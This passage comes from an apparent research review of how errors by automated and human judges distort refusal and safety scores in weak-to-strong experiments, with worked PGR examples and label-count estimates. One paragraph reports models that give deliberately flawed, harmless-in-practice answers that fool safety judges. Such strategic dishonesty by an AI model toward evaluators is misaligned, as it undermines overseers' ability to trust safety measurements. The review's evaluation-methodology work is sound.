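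Kim and Kim also compared four graders, but only on the explanation-only version of Llama-3.1-8B. Two of the graders were the same Llama-3.3-70B model with different instructions. The stricter instructions tell the model to reject replies that refuse first or are too vague to be useful. Kim and Kim used these instructions for their main results on harmless prompts. The table shows the share of the 550 responses that each grader counted as compliant. Cohen's kappa measures agreement with the human verdicts. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

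| Grader | XSTest | OKTest | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama judge, lenient instructions | 81% | 75% | 0.48 |
| WildGuard | 79% | 68% | 0.60 |
| Llama judge, strict instructions | 71% | 60% | 0.81 |
| People | 74% | 58% | |

The lenient judge had correctly graded 98% of 120 validation responses, but here it overstated compliance on OKTest by 17 points. Part of this difference comes from grading policy, because the human graders also had strict instructions. If only the student wrote vague replies of this kind, a 17-point overstatement would add 0.85 to PGR when the true gap was 20 points. PGR would be too low if only the ceiling model wrote them. Because the comparison included just one model, it can't show whether the judges were equally lenient toward the others.

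A pilot for *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) also suggests that differences between conditions can be more stable than the rates themselves. Changing the judge raised the overall rate of unsafe compliance from 6.4% to 17.4%, but the main difference between conditions fell only from 11.5 to 9.9 points, and the matching difference in refusals from 11.0 to 8.8. PGR would be equally stable only if the student's gain and the full gap shrank by the same proportion.

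Agreement between judges is also weaker evidence than it seems, because judges can share mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tests this on responses that three of its judges had all misclassified. The remaining judge was usually wrong too, with accuracies such as 17% and 30%. If the judges' errors were independent, its accuracy would have stayed near its usual level of just above 50%.

### Harm judges and refusal judges make opposite mistakes

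Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) published enough detail in *SARSteer* to calculate p and q. They tested a way to make models refuse harmful spoken requests, and used a language model to judge whether each response was unsafe. Annotators then labeled 500 of the responses without knowing which model wrote them, whether the defense was active or what the judge had decided.

| | Judge accepted | Judge rejected |
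|---|---|---|
| People called it safe | 271 | 43 |
| People called it unsafe | 3 | 183 |

The judge accepted 271 of 314 safe responses, so p = 0.86, and rejected 183 of 186 unsafe ones, so q = 0.98. It agreed with the annotators on 90.8% of responses but understated the share of safe responses, at 54.8% instead of 62.8%.

In all 43 false rejections, the response began with a clear refusal and continued with harmless material on the same subject, such as an explanation of the danger or a legal alternative. OpenAI's safe-completion training rewards this kind of response, so the judge's error might lower scores most for a ceiling model trained on good examples of it.

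With these error rates in the running example, PGR would rise from 0.5 to 0.95 if p were ten points lower for only the ceiling model, and fall to 0.09 if p were ten points lower for only the student. The 500 responses came from five models, but the published table combines them, so it doesn't show whether p varied from model to model.

Lin and colleagues argue that their judge overstates the danger and that the true benefit of their defense is, if anything, larger than reported. This follows if the judge has the same error rates with and without the defense, because equal error rates shrink the measured difference between the two. The direction of the errors alone isn't enough to support the claim, because if the judge falsely rejected more responses from the undefended models, the reported benefit would be too large.

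Judges that look for refusals tend to err the other way, by finding too many. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), one of the researchers checked 89 responses on which two judges agreed. The judges were wrong about eight, and in seven of these they had labeled compliance as a full or partial refusal. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) compared the verdicts of a panel of three automated judges with those of three human annotators on 50 responses. The panel made five errors, and in each it labeled as a refusal a response that most of the annotators considered a non-refusal.

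A refusal judge could accept a refusal followed by safe help, while a harm judge could reject it. If only the student writes such responses, only the harm judge would lower PGR. If the student begins with a refusal but then gives harmful instructions, a refusal judge might wrongly accept the response and raise PGR.

On harmless prompts, a falsely detected refusal lowers a model's score. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) gives one of the few direct estimates of how much this error can differ between conditions. The researchers asked models harmless questions as text or with an image and had a person label 100 of the replies. The judge overstated refusals by 4.1 points for text and 7.8 points for images. If the judge overstated refusals by an extra 3.8 points on the student's replies alone, and the measured gap were 14 points, PGR would fall by 0.27.

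The estimate is very uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from −8.3 to 15.9 points, which includes both no difference and a difference larger than the whole gap. Agreement with the human labels was higher for images (kappa 0.84) than for text (0.74), although the judge overstated refusals more for images. Like a simple agreement rate, kappa doesn't distinguish false refusals from false compliances, so a model with a higher kappa can still have a more biased score.

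### A judge that was accurate overall but wrong about one condition

In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) tested whether different types of language model represent refusal similarly. They found a pattern of internal activity linked to refusal in one model, translated it into a second model's internal representation, and removed it there. If the two models share the pattern, the second model should start answering harmful requests. As a control, they removed a random pattern instead, which should have much less effect.

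The automated judge, Llama-Guard-3, agreed with the human raters on 94.8% of the 97 responses in the check, and its five errors were all false alarms. Despite this high overall agreement, it classified 32.3% of RWKV-6's responses in the control condition as harmful compliance, while the raters found harmful compliance in only one of the 17 they assessed (5.9%).

| RWKV-6 condition | Harmful compliance, judge | Harmful compliance, people |
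|---|---|---|
| No removal | 3.0% | |
| Random pattern removed | 32.3% | 5.9% |
| Refusal pattern removed | 54.7% | 60.7% |

Using the raters' figures instead of the judge's changes the conclusion about the control. With the judge's figures, the random pattern had 57% of the effect of the refusal pattern: (32.3 − 3.0) / (54.7 − 3.0). With the raters' figures and the same 3.0% baseline, it had about 5%. PGR is a ratio of the same form. If the judge's false rejection rate were 26 points higher on the student's responses than on the others', the error would be larger than the 20-point gap in the running example, and PGR would be far too low. The same error on the ceiling model's responses would make PGR too high or reverse the gap.

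The human estimate for the control is rough, since one harmful response out of 17 gives a 95% interval of about 1% to 27%. The raters also assessed only a small sample of the responses behind the judge's 32.3%, so chance explains part of the difference. Still, the judge's figure is outside the interval, and a reader could not have detected the problem from the overall accuracy of 94.8%.

Damaged text can also cause judge errors that are concentrated in one condition. One method that Bosco and Srinivasan tested reduced the model's output to repetitive text. The judge marked every response as harmful compliance, although only about one in ten passed a coherence test. If the student's training failed in the same way, this judge would reject nearly everything the student wrote. That would be correct under a policy that requires a sensible reply, but it would make PGR too low under a policy that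 forbids only harm.

*Look Before You Steer* (2026) shows that judge error can grow with the strength of an intervention. The researchers pushed models toward refusal by different amounts and compared a keyword rule with a separate judge on 160 responses. The two agreed on 78.1% of responses overall, but on only 60% and 50% at the two strongest settings, where the text became repetitive. A rule that never detected a refusal would also score 50% on a sample with equal numbers of refusals and non-refusals. Across all settings, the keyword rule detected 46 of the 80 refusals and wrongly flagged one non-refusal, so if refusal is the acceptable response, p is 0.58 and q is 0.99. A student that refused in unusual words, or whose text had partly broken down, would get too low a PGR.

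A separate category for broken or irrelevant output helps only if the judge can apply it. In *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026), GPT-4o sorted replies into refusals, full responses and non-responses, and agreed with human raters on 81.1% of them. The most common disagreement was between full responses and non-responses. If the judge labeled a student's non-responses to harmless prompts as full responses, PGR would be too high. On harmful prompts, the same mistake would lower PGR under a policy that accepts any harmless output.

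### Apologies, instructions and similarity to the judge

The wording of a response can influence a judge even when the substance stays the same. According to *A Coin Flip for Safety*, *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) found that an apology at the start of a response shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%. That figure is for choices between responses rather than separate verdicts on each, but the finding matters for weak-to-strong experiments because a student can learn from its supervisor to apologize.

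Suppose the supervisor and the student both apologize before giving harmful answers, the ceiling model doesn't, and the apology reduces the judge's q from 0.8 to 0.6. PGR rises from 0.5 to 0.83 because the judge overstates the supervisor's and student's scores, which nearly closes the measured gap between the student and the ceiling model. If only the ceiling model apologizes, PGR falls to 0.39.

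The wording of the judge's instructions also affects its verdicts. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave 25 judges pairs of instructions that asked the same question in different words. They also repeated each instruction unchanged to measure how often a judge disagreed with itself. Rewording the instructions caused more disagreement than repeating them on all four tasks, which covered general qualities such as accuracy and coherence. For safety, *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) cites a study in which the choice of instructions changed the measured rate of harmful responses by up to 24.2 points.

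Researchers can keep this error from differing across models by using the same judge and instructions for all three. Reusing a ceiling score graded under older instructions would reintroduce the difference. If those instructions were more lenient, the ceiling score would be too high relative to the student's, and PGR would be too low.

Similarity between the judge and the model under test is harder to avoid. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that language-model judges favor models similar to themselves. In a weak-to-strong experiment, the judge could resemble the weak supervisor, the strong pretrained model or the model that wrote the trusted responses. Suppose the judge adds 0.03 to the measured rate of any model it resembles, and the rates would otherwise be 0.62, 0.69 and 0.76.

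| Models that get three extra points | PGR |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| Student and ceiling model | 0.59 |
| Weak supervisor and student | 0.64 |
| Ceiling model only | 0.41 |
| Weak supervisor only | 0.36 |

The second row could apply if the judge belongs to the same family as the strong pretrained model. The third could apply if the judge resembles the supervisor and the student has picked up the supervisor's habits. The fourth could apply if the judge also wrote the ceiling model's training responses.

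Kim and Kim's results allow a small test of whether a judge favors its own model family, because their main judge and one of the four models they trained were both Llama models. Averaged over the three training conditions and two benchmarks, the Llama judge scored the Llama model 0.5 points lower than GPT-5.1 did, and the other three models between 0.2 points lower and 2 points higher. This shows no sign of favoritism. But all four models learned from responses that the Llama judge had edited, so they may all have resembled it to some extent.

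### Judges that decline to grade

Some language models refuse to grade sensitive material. When Menezes and colleagues used Claude to score six models on a Portuguese benchmark, Claude declined to score answers to two of the six safety prompts, regardless of the model or the answer. The software left those prompts out of the average without a warning, so each safety score was based on only four prompts. The same problem affected all eight of the project's earlier reports that used the benchmark.

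The judge did not grade the same set of prompts for every model, so the comparison is still fair on the prompts that remain. Dropping the ungraded prompts could still raise or lower PGR, because the student may have recovered more or less of the gap on them than on the rest. If they were the most dangerous requests, the experiment would lose the part of the test that matters most for safety.

The bias is different when a judge is more likely to refuse to grade some responses than others. Suppose the judge grades without error but refuses to grade half of the harmful responses. As before, each model answers 100 prompts, and the three models give 60, 70 and 80 acceptable responses respectively.

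| Treatment of declined items | Weak supervisor | Student | Ceiling model | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 60/80 = 75.0% | 70/85 = 82.4% | 80/90 = 88.9% | 0.53 |
| Counted as unacceptable | 60% | 70% | 80% | 0.50 |
| Counted as acceptable | 80% | 85% | 90% | 0.50 |

Dropping the items the judge declines to grade changes PGR even though the judge treats all three models alike. Each model's score then has a different denominator, so the measured rate is no longer a linear function of the true rate and the errors don't cancel exactly. Counting every declined item the same way makes the function linear again. The bias from dropping items is small here, but it grows if the judge declines more often for one model. If it declined half of the student's harmful responses and none of the others, dropping them would raise PGR to 1.12.

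Bellibatlu and colleagues record items the judge declines to grade separately from output that their software can't read. Doing this for each model would show whether the missing verdicts are spread evenly across the models. Researchers could then calculate PGR twice, first counting all the declined items as acceptable and then counting them all as unacceptable.

A check that covers only one model can cause a similar imbalance. Menezes and colleagues used a keyword rule to measure refusals, then read the six responses from their own model that the rule hadn't counted. Four were refusals phrased in ways the rule missed. Counting them would raise the model's refusal rate from 97.2% to 99.1%, but the published comparison with other models uses the uncorrected rate. If researchers corrected only the student's score, PGR would be too high.

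### Disagreement among human annotators

Human annotators also have a p and a q, because strict annotators reject some acceptable responses and lenient ones accept some unacceptable ones. These errors affect PGR in the same way as a program's errors.

If one annotator grades the student and a stricter one grades the ceiling model, PGR will be too high. Kim and Kim shuffled their 550 responses before dividing them among five graduate students. In a comparison of several models, shuffling would spread each annotator's habits across all the models. It wouldn't help if one model wrote more ambiguous responses. The uneven disagreement between GPT-4 and the human raters in the MACPO study suggests this can happen.

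Disagreement gives a rough idea of how large human errors are. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, pairs of annotators agreed on 82% to 90% of the refusal labels. If two annotators each misjudge a share e of responses, and their errors are independent, they agree on

1 − 2e(1 − e)

An agreement rate of 86% implies that each annotator's error rate, e, is about 0.076, so even a perfect judge would match a single annotator only about 92% of the time. A majority of three such annotators would be wrong about 1.6% of the time. The true rate is probably higher, because an ambiguous response can mislead several people in the same way.

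Automated judges often make errors on the same responses that people disagree about. The panel in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* agreed with all 39 unanimous human labels, and all five of its errors were among the 11 responses on which the annotators split two to one. Excluding those 11 would have raised the panel's agreement with people from 90% to 100%. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), WildGuard agreed with individual annotators on XSTest about as often as they agreed with each other, and it matched the majority label on 89.5% of responses.

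Several studies drop disputed items. Bosco and Srinivasan excluded 34 of 300 responses because their two raters disagreed. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* reports 91% agreement after excluding 11 responses on which the two automated judges disagreed; counting those as errors would reduce it to 81%. Such exclusions make a judge look better than it is. They can also hide differential error if disputed responses are more common for one model. For example, a student that mixes refusals with partial help might have many more disputed responses than a ceiling model that refuses plainly. A check based only on undisputed responses could then show equal error rates for both, even though the judge's errors on the student's disputed responses distort PGR.

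Harm seems to be harder to agree on than refusal. For *PowerBench* (2026), annotators labeled 60 responses to requests that could help someone gain or misuse power, with a kappa of 0.42 for harmfulness. The majority called six responses harmful. The automated judge called none of the 60 harmful, yet it agreed with the majority on 90% of them. If "acceptable" means harmless, the judge had p = 1 and q = 0, so J was 0. If it called every response from all three models in a weak-to-strong experiment harmless, each model would score 100% and PGR would be undefined.

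## How strong the judge must be and how many trusted labels are still needed

A judge can be strong in general capability, in knowledge of a subject, or in accuracy at one grading task, and a model that is strong in one may be weak in the others. PGR depends directly on accuracy at the grading task, which p and q describe. General capability and subject knowledge matter only as far as they improve that accuracy, so requiring a judge at least as strong as the student in general capability may not reduce judge errors.

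### General capability and grading accuracy

A small judge can beat larger ones at a task it was trained for. In *Reliable to Expressive*, Lim, Choi and Kim (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B to apply written safety rules and compared it with other judges on 520 human-labeled responses about financial risks such as fraud and money laundering. Every judge graded the responses under three differently worded sets of rules.

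| Judge | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, tuned for the task | 94.1% | 94.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B, before tuning | 85.2% | 91.4% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 92.2% | 94.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, a reasoning model | 85.0% | 92.5% |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | 59.6% | 84.2% |

With 520 responses, an accuracy of 94% has a standard error of about one point, so the tuned judge's lead over gpt-oss-safeguard may be due to chance. The tuned judge beats its untuned version by about nine points under two of the three sets of rules. Llama-Guard-3 is also a specialized safety judge, but its result under the rules where it did worst implies a p of about 0.22 and a q of about 0.84. That gives a J of 0.07, so its verdicts under those rules contained almost no information.

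*Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) likewise concludes that specialized judges are unsuitable outside their specialty. In its tests, some mid-sized general models graded well, and the best judge reached an F1 score of about 96%.

Whether a model can answer a question correctly is a poor guide to whether it can grade another model's answer to that question. In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models answer questions from 21 tasks and then grade other models' answers to the same questions. Models that answered better overall also tended to grade better, but the link was weak on individual questions. Once the researchers controlled for whether the graded answer was right, the correlation between answering a question correctly and grading an answer to it correctly was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 cases and never above 0.5. The judges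 also marked too many answers as correct, by 11 to 22 percentage points on average.

Grading can be much easier than answering. *Locomo-Plus* (2026), a test of chatbots' memory, argues this about checking whether a reply respects a constraint from earlier in the conversation. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) reports a test of four leading models on obscure knowledge. Human graders judged only 35% to 44% of each model's answers complete, yet the judge, GPT-5.6-Sol, matched the human verdicts on 90% to 93% of responses. It overstated the models' scores by 0.9 to 2.0 points but ranked them in the same order as the human graders did. GPT-5.6-Sol was one of the four models, and it overstated its own score the most.

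Recognizing a plain refusal is probably easier still. A judge doesn't need to know chemistry to see that "I can't help with that" gives no instructions for making a bomb.

### When the judge has to know the subject

Technical content is harder to grade. If a policy counts a response as harmful only when it would help someone cause harm, as the test in *HarmMetric Eval* does, the judge has to know whether the instructions would work.

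Models have done badly at some grading that requires expertise. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), a language model graded answers to the qualifying exam for a Polish legal tribunal, and its grades differed substantially from those of the expert examiners. This was one exam with 2025 models, so it is weak evidence about current models. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) found more generally, in *No Free Labels*, that a judge can agree well with people overall and still struggle on the questions it can't answer itself.

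Their remedy is to give the judge a correct answer written by a person. With better reference answers, the small model Qwen 2.5 7B agreed with human graders more often than GPT-4o did with machine-written ones. In a refusal test, an expert might instead write a note for each prompt, listing the details that would make a response dangerous. Such notes may not always work. Dongryeol Lee and colleagues (2026) found that judges' scores become unreliable when the reference answer contradicts what the judge learned in training.

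Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2026) report in *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* that some leading models answer harmful requests with text that sounds dangerous but contains subtle errors that make it harmless in practice. These responses fooled every output-only judge tested, but simple classifiers that read the model's internal activity detected them.

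If the policy forbids only real help with wrongdoing, such a response is acceptable and the judge is wrong to reject it. In the running example, suppose 10 of the student's 70 acceptable responses were of this kind and neither of the other models wrote any. An otherwise perfect judge would then score the student at 60%, the same as the supervisor, and PGR would be 0. The error could easily differ between models. Panfilov and colleagues found that more capable models are better at this kind of deception and that even models from the same family vary unpredictably.

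### How a weaker judge can reverse a ranking

A judge weaker than the student is certain to mislead in one setting. Suppose a weak supervisor sorts 100 prompts into harmful and harmless and gets 80 right. The student gets those 80 and 5 more right, and the ceiling model gets those 80 and 15 more right. The researchers have no trusted labels, so they score all three models against the supervisor's answers.

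| | Truly correct | Matches the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 80 | 100 |
| Student | 85 | 95 |
| Ceiling model | 95 | 85 |

Each time the student corrects one of the supervisor's mistakes, it loses a point. Dorner and colleagues prove that in two-way classification, the judge always ranks better models in exactly the reverse order if they are right wherever the judge is right. PGR is one third in both columns because its numerator and denominator both change sign. But anyone reading the three scores would conclude that training on trusted labels had made the model worse.

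Real models don't fit the assumption perfectly. Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B's answers to score ten leading models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which Llama's own accuracy was 79%. The ranking changed a great deal but did not fully reverse.

A judge of refusals reads the response and applies a policy to it instead of comparing it with an answer of its own, so the judge can be less capable than the student and still rank the three models correctly. The argument still applies if the judge decides for itself whether the request is harmful and then accepts any response that fits that decision. A student that correctly answers a harmless but alarming question would then lose a point whenever the judge misread the question.

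### Correcting the judge with a sample of trusted labels

Researchers can also accept that the judge is biased, measure the bias and subtract it. The usual method is prediction-powered inference, or PPI. For one model, it has four steps:

1. The judge grades a large random sample of the model's responses.
2. The researchers draw a smaller random sample and obtain both a judge's verdict and a trusted label for each response in it.
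3. In the smaller sample, they subtract the judge's acceptance rate from the trusted acceptance rate. The result is the correction.
4. They add the correction to the judge's acceptance rate in the large sample.

The table applies this to an earlier example, in which the judge had p = 0.9 and q = 0.8, but p was only 0.8 on the student's responses because the judge wrongly rejected more of them. The table leaves out sampling error.

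| | Weak supervisor | Student | Ceiling model | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's acceptance rate | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0 |
| Correction | −0.02 | +0.08 | +0.04 | |
| Corrected rate | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.5 |

Measuring PGR requires trusted labels for all three models. If the researchers had labels only for the student and added the same 0.08 correction to all three rates, it would cancel and PGR would stay at 0. If they corrected only the student's rate, PGR would be 0.57. Dorner and colleagues point out that judge bias can vary so much between models that researchers have to estimate it separately for each one.

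*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) notes that each extra verdict from the judge makes the estimate more precise without adding bias. But only more trusted labels reduce the random error in the correction.

The smaller sample has to be random. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people labeled only responses that another judge had flagged, so those labels couldn't correct a judge's score on the full set. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) uses a related method that lets researchers sample some responses more heavily than others, as long as every response has a known chance of selection and they weight the labels accordingly.

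The trusted labels also have to be accurate, because PPI moves the judge's score toward the labelers' decisions. If the labelers can't tell working instructions from plausible nonsense, the corrected rate will contain their mistakes.

Judge scores still need the correction even when the judge agrees closely with people. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, advises researchers never to run significance tests on raw judge scores. In Arawjo's simulations, for many of the usual measures of agreement on numeric scores, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was "almost perfect".

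### The most a judge can save

How many trusted labels the judge saves depends on ρ, the correlation between its verdicts and the trusted labels. With unlimited verdicts, the judge reduces the number of labels needed by a fraction ρ². For accept-or-reject verdicts,

ρ² = J² × b(1 − b) / [m(1 − m)]

This saving requires a refinement of PPI that gives the judge less weight when its verdicts are less informative. Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can save more when labels and verdicts are drawn at random.

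Their main theorem concerns judges that are no better at grading than the model is at its task. If the judge's agreement with the trusted labels is at least 0.5 and no higher than the model's score, b, then ρ² is at most 0.5, so the judge can save at most half of the trusted labels, however many verdicts it gives. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model can save at most three quarters of them.

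The theorem compares the judge's accuracy with the model's score and doesn't depend on the judge's general capability. This matters for safety tests because well-trained models often have very high scores. Suppose 98% of a model's responses are acceptable, and the judge accepts 97% of the acceptable ones (p = 0.97) and rejects 90% of the unacceptable ones (q = 0.9). Out of 10,000 responses, the judge wrongly rejects 294 of the 9,800 acceptable ones and correctly rejects 180 of the 200 unacceptable ones. Its agreement is 0.969, below the model's score of 0.98, and 62% of its rejections are wrong.

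For this judge and model, ρ² is 0.33, so unlimited verdicts reduce the number of trusted labels needed by a third. The basic four-step version of PPI would give an estimate with 56% more variance than the trusted labels alone, because the judge's false rejections add more noise than its verdicts remove. The refined version avoids this by giving the judge's verdicts a weight of 0.38.

A high agreement rate doesn't guarantee that a judge will reduce the number of trusted labels needed. A judge that accepted 98% of this model's responses at random would agree with the trusted labels 96% of the time and get the average score right, but its verdicts would contain no information about which responses were acceptable.

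Dorner and colleagues also checked the limit on two benchmarks. On MMLU, judges saved more than half of the labels only when leading models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, which compares chat replies, GPT-4 came close to saving half for some models but never reached half. These were 2024 models, and newer judges will save more only if their grading errors have become rarer relative to the failures of the models they grade.

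Dorner and colleagues state that the limit does not apply when judging is substantially easier than the task itself. The obscure-knowledge test in *Blind Men and the Elephant* is probably an example, since the judge's agreement was more than twice the models' scores. Cohen's kappa averaged 0.85 there, and if ρ was about the same, the judge could save more than 70% of the labels.

Whether the theorem's limit applies to a refusal test can depend on the prompts. A well-trained model might refuse ordinary harmful prompts 98% of the time, and the limit would then apply to all but the most accurate judges. If the prompts were designed to defeat its safety training, the same model might respond acceptably only 60% of the time, and a fairly ordinary judge would be exempt. Even an exempt judge may not greatly reduce the number of trusted labels needed. In the running example, the judge's agreement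 is between 0.86 and 0.88, above all three models' scores, yet ρ² is only 0.43 to 0.50.

Arawjo suggests that a judge is worth using if ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. By that rule, the judge in the running example is good enough, and the one that graded the 98% model is borderline.

### How many labels a PGR takes

The next table gives the number of trusted labels needed per model to estimate PGR with a standard error of 0.05, or a 95% interval of about ±0.1. The true PGR is 0.5 in every row. The counts follow from the earlier standard-error formula, with each model's variance reduced by the fraction ρ² in the last column.

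| True rates (supervisor, student, ceiling) | Judge | Trusted labels alone | With unlimited verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 | p = 0.9, q = 0.8 | 3,100 | 1,600 |
| 0.60, 0.62, 0.64 | p = 0.9, q = 0.8 | 88,000 | 44,000 |
| 0.94, 0.96, 0.98 | p = 0.97, q = 0.9 | 14,000 | 7,300 |

The judge roughly halves the number of labels needed in each row, but the size of the gap matters far more. Reducing the gap from 20 points to 4 multiplies the number of labels by about 28 when the rates stay near 0.6. The third row also has a four-point gap but needs fewer labels than the second because rates near 1 vary less from sample to sample. If a standard error of 0.1 is acceptable, every count falls to a quarter.

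Judge verdicts save fewer trusted labels when their number is limited. The first row would require about 1,900 trusted labels with 10,000 verdicts per model, and about 2,300 with 5,000. Kim describes the same diminishing returns in a study that would need 200 human labels without a judge. If ρ² is 0.7, 2,000 verdicts reduce that number to 65, but no number of verdicts can reduce it below 60.

Researchers can need slightly fewer labels if they divide them unevenly among the three models. When PGR is near 0.5, an error in the student's rate affects PGR about twice as much as an equal error in the supervisor's or ceiling model's rate. In the first row, the best division is about 2,200 labels for the student, 1,100 for the supervisor and 1,000 for the ceiling model. This totals 4,300 labels, compared with nearly 4,900 for an equal division.

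It also helps to label more of the responses that the judge grades less accurately. Kim considers 1,000 items split evenly between a type the judge predicts well (ρ² = 0.8) and a type it predicts badly (ρ² = 0.3). Matching the precision of 200 human labels takes 94 labels if 33 go to the first type and 61 to the second. If 150 go to the first type and 45 to the second, it takes 195, only five fewer than without the judge. In Kim's calculations, the best split needs at most about 13% fewer labels than an even one. In a refusal experiment, the two types might be responses to harmful and harmless prompts.

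These totals are for one student. To compare ten training methods, researchers could reuse the labels for the supervisor and the ceiling model, but they would need new ones for each student's responses. At 1,600 labels per model, the twelve models would need about 19,000 in total. Stored labels would make this labeling unnecessary, as they did for Wen and colleagues' agents.

Very small samples of human labels can't give a usable PGR. Arawjo's software doesn't report statistics from fewer than 15 human labels. With 15 labels per model, the first row's PGR would have a standard error of about 0.5, even with unlimited judge verdicts.

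### Assumptions about the judge's error rates

PPI makes no assumptions about p and q. Shen and colleagues add some assumptions about them to get more out of a small set of labels. Their method keeps each error rate within a range estimated from the labels, then finds the failure rate and error rates that together best fit all the labels and verdicts.

In a test estimating the share of unsafe responses from Alpaca-7B, with Llama 3.3 70B as the judge, the method's average squared error was about 9% lower than that of the best existing methods. That is the same gain as having roughly 10% more labels. When the method also grouped responses by the judge's confidence and estimated error rates separately for each group, its error was more than 30% lower than that of the existing methods when labels were few, the same gain as having at least 40% more labels.

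Shen and colleagues show that fixing the error rates at slightly wrong values biases the estimate, and that this bias doesn't shrink as the data grow, so with enough labels a method without such assumptions becomes more accurate. For a very safe model, nearly all of the risk of bias comes from p. If 98% of responses are acceptable, an error of one percentage point in p distorts the estimate 49 times as much as the same error in q.

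Reusing error rates from an earlier experiment would reduce the number of trusted labels needed, but those rates may no longer hold for a newer model. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges to pick which of two answers to a difficult math problem was correct. Some judges learned from the answers of older, weaker models, which solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and others from the answers of newer, stronger models, which solved 42% to 50%.

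All nine judges trained on the weaker models' answers were less accurate on the stronger models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Training on the stronger models' answers instead improved accuracy on those answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points. These judges lost little accuracy on the weaker models' answers, where they were between 3.3 points worse and 2.1 points better than the judges trained on those answers. Nearly all the judges also did worse on questions they hadn't seen in training, in one case by 10 points.

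Math answers aren't refusals, and accuracy at choosing between two answers doesn't give p or q, but a weak-to-strong experiment also combines weaker and stronger models. A judge fine-tuned on responses like the supervisor's could pass every check on such responses and still be less accurate on those of the student and the ceiling model, which would produce differential judge error. Singh and colleagues' results favor training the judge on responses from the stronger models, or updating an existing judge with them.

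## Whether the weak-to-strong setup stays meaningful for generated refusals

If researchers have a judge good enough to grade thousands of refusals, they could have used it to train the student. This leads to an argument that the experiment is circular:

1. PGR needs a score for the weak supervisor, the student and the ceiling model.
2. Scoring generated replies needs a judge that can tell acceptable replies from unacceptable ones.
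3. A judge that can do this could have supervised the student.
4. So if the judge is competent, weak supervision was unnecessary, and if it isn't, nobody should trust the score.

The same argument would also count against the original classification experiments. Burns and colleagues had correct labels for every dataset and trained a ceiling model on them, so they could have trained the student on them too. They withheld the labels from the student to learn what happens when nobody has them. Generated refusals add a difficulty, though, because the judge that researchers withhold also makes mistakes.

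### Why researchers hold back a judge they have

PGR needs three scores, but researchers can learn something about a student without any. Burns and colleagues suggest that a student that has learned the intended task should give consistent answers and should sometimes disagree with its supervisor. For refusals, researchers could check whether a student treats two wordings of the same request alike. Because a student can be consistently wrong, consistency checks can expose a failure but can't measure recovery.

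Scoring replies also takes less competence than the argument implies. A judge with p = 0.9 and q = 0.8 makes many mistakes, but it gives the right PGR if its error rates are the same for all three models. If the rates differ, a random sample of trusted labels can correct the estimate, though the labeling may be expensive.

A competent judge could usually have supervised the student, but that isn't an objection to an experiment meant to imitate a future without such a judge. Ajeya Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed a similar design called sandwiching, which uses one group of people who know less than the model about a task and another who know more. The less knowledgeable group tries to get good work out of the model, and the experts then check the result. Cotra endorsed a commenter's condition that the experts and their data stay out of training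 entirely. In a weak-to-strong experiment, the weak supervisor takes the place of the less knowledgeable group, and the judge that of the experts.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simplified version in which participants answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with a model that often got the answers wrong. Some questions came from MMLU, a set of exam questions, and others from QuALITY, a test on long stories that participants had five minutes to consult.

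| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

With the model's help, people closed 55% of the gap between their unaided score and the experts' score on MMLU, and 63% on QuALITY. The experiment was small, with four participants counted for each task, but it shows that people can extract good answers from a model they can't fully check. This finding is useful even though Bowman and colleagues already had the correct answers.

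Their experiment broke Cotra's condition by showing participants the correct answer after each question. Weak-to-strong experiments usually break it too, because researchers fine-tune the weak supervisor on trusted labels. People supervising a future system would have no such training. Burns and colleagues mention labels from third graders as one alternative. For refusals, researchers could ask people who haven't read the policy to write the training replies, and give the policy only to the judge.

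Another reply to the circularity argument is that grading a test can take fewer trusted labels than supervising training, but this depends on the kind of training. In the earlier example with a 20-point gap, estimating PGR to within about ±0.1 took 3,100 trusted labels per model, or 9,300 in all. Yang and colleagues' training sets had only 4,000 pairs each, so the test could need more labels than fine-tuning on a fixed dataset. The saving is much clearer in reinforcement learning, where the judge has to grade new replies at every step. A run of 1,000 steps with 500 replies per step would need half a million verdicts.

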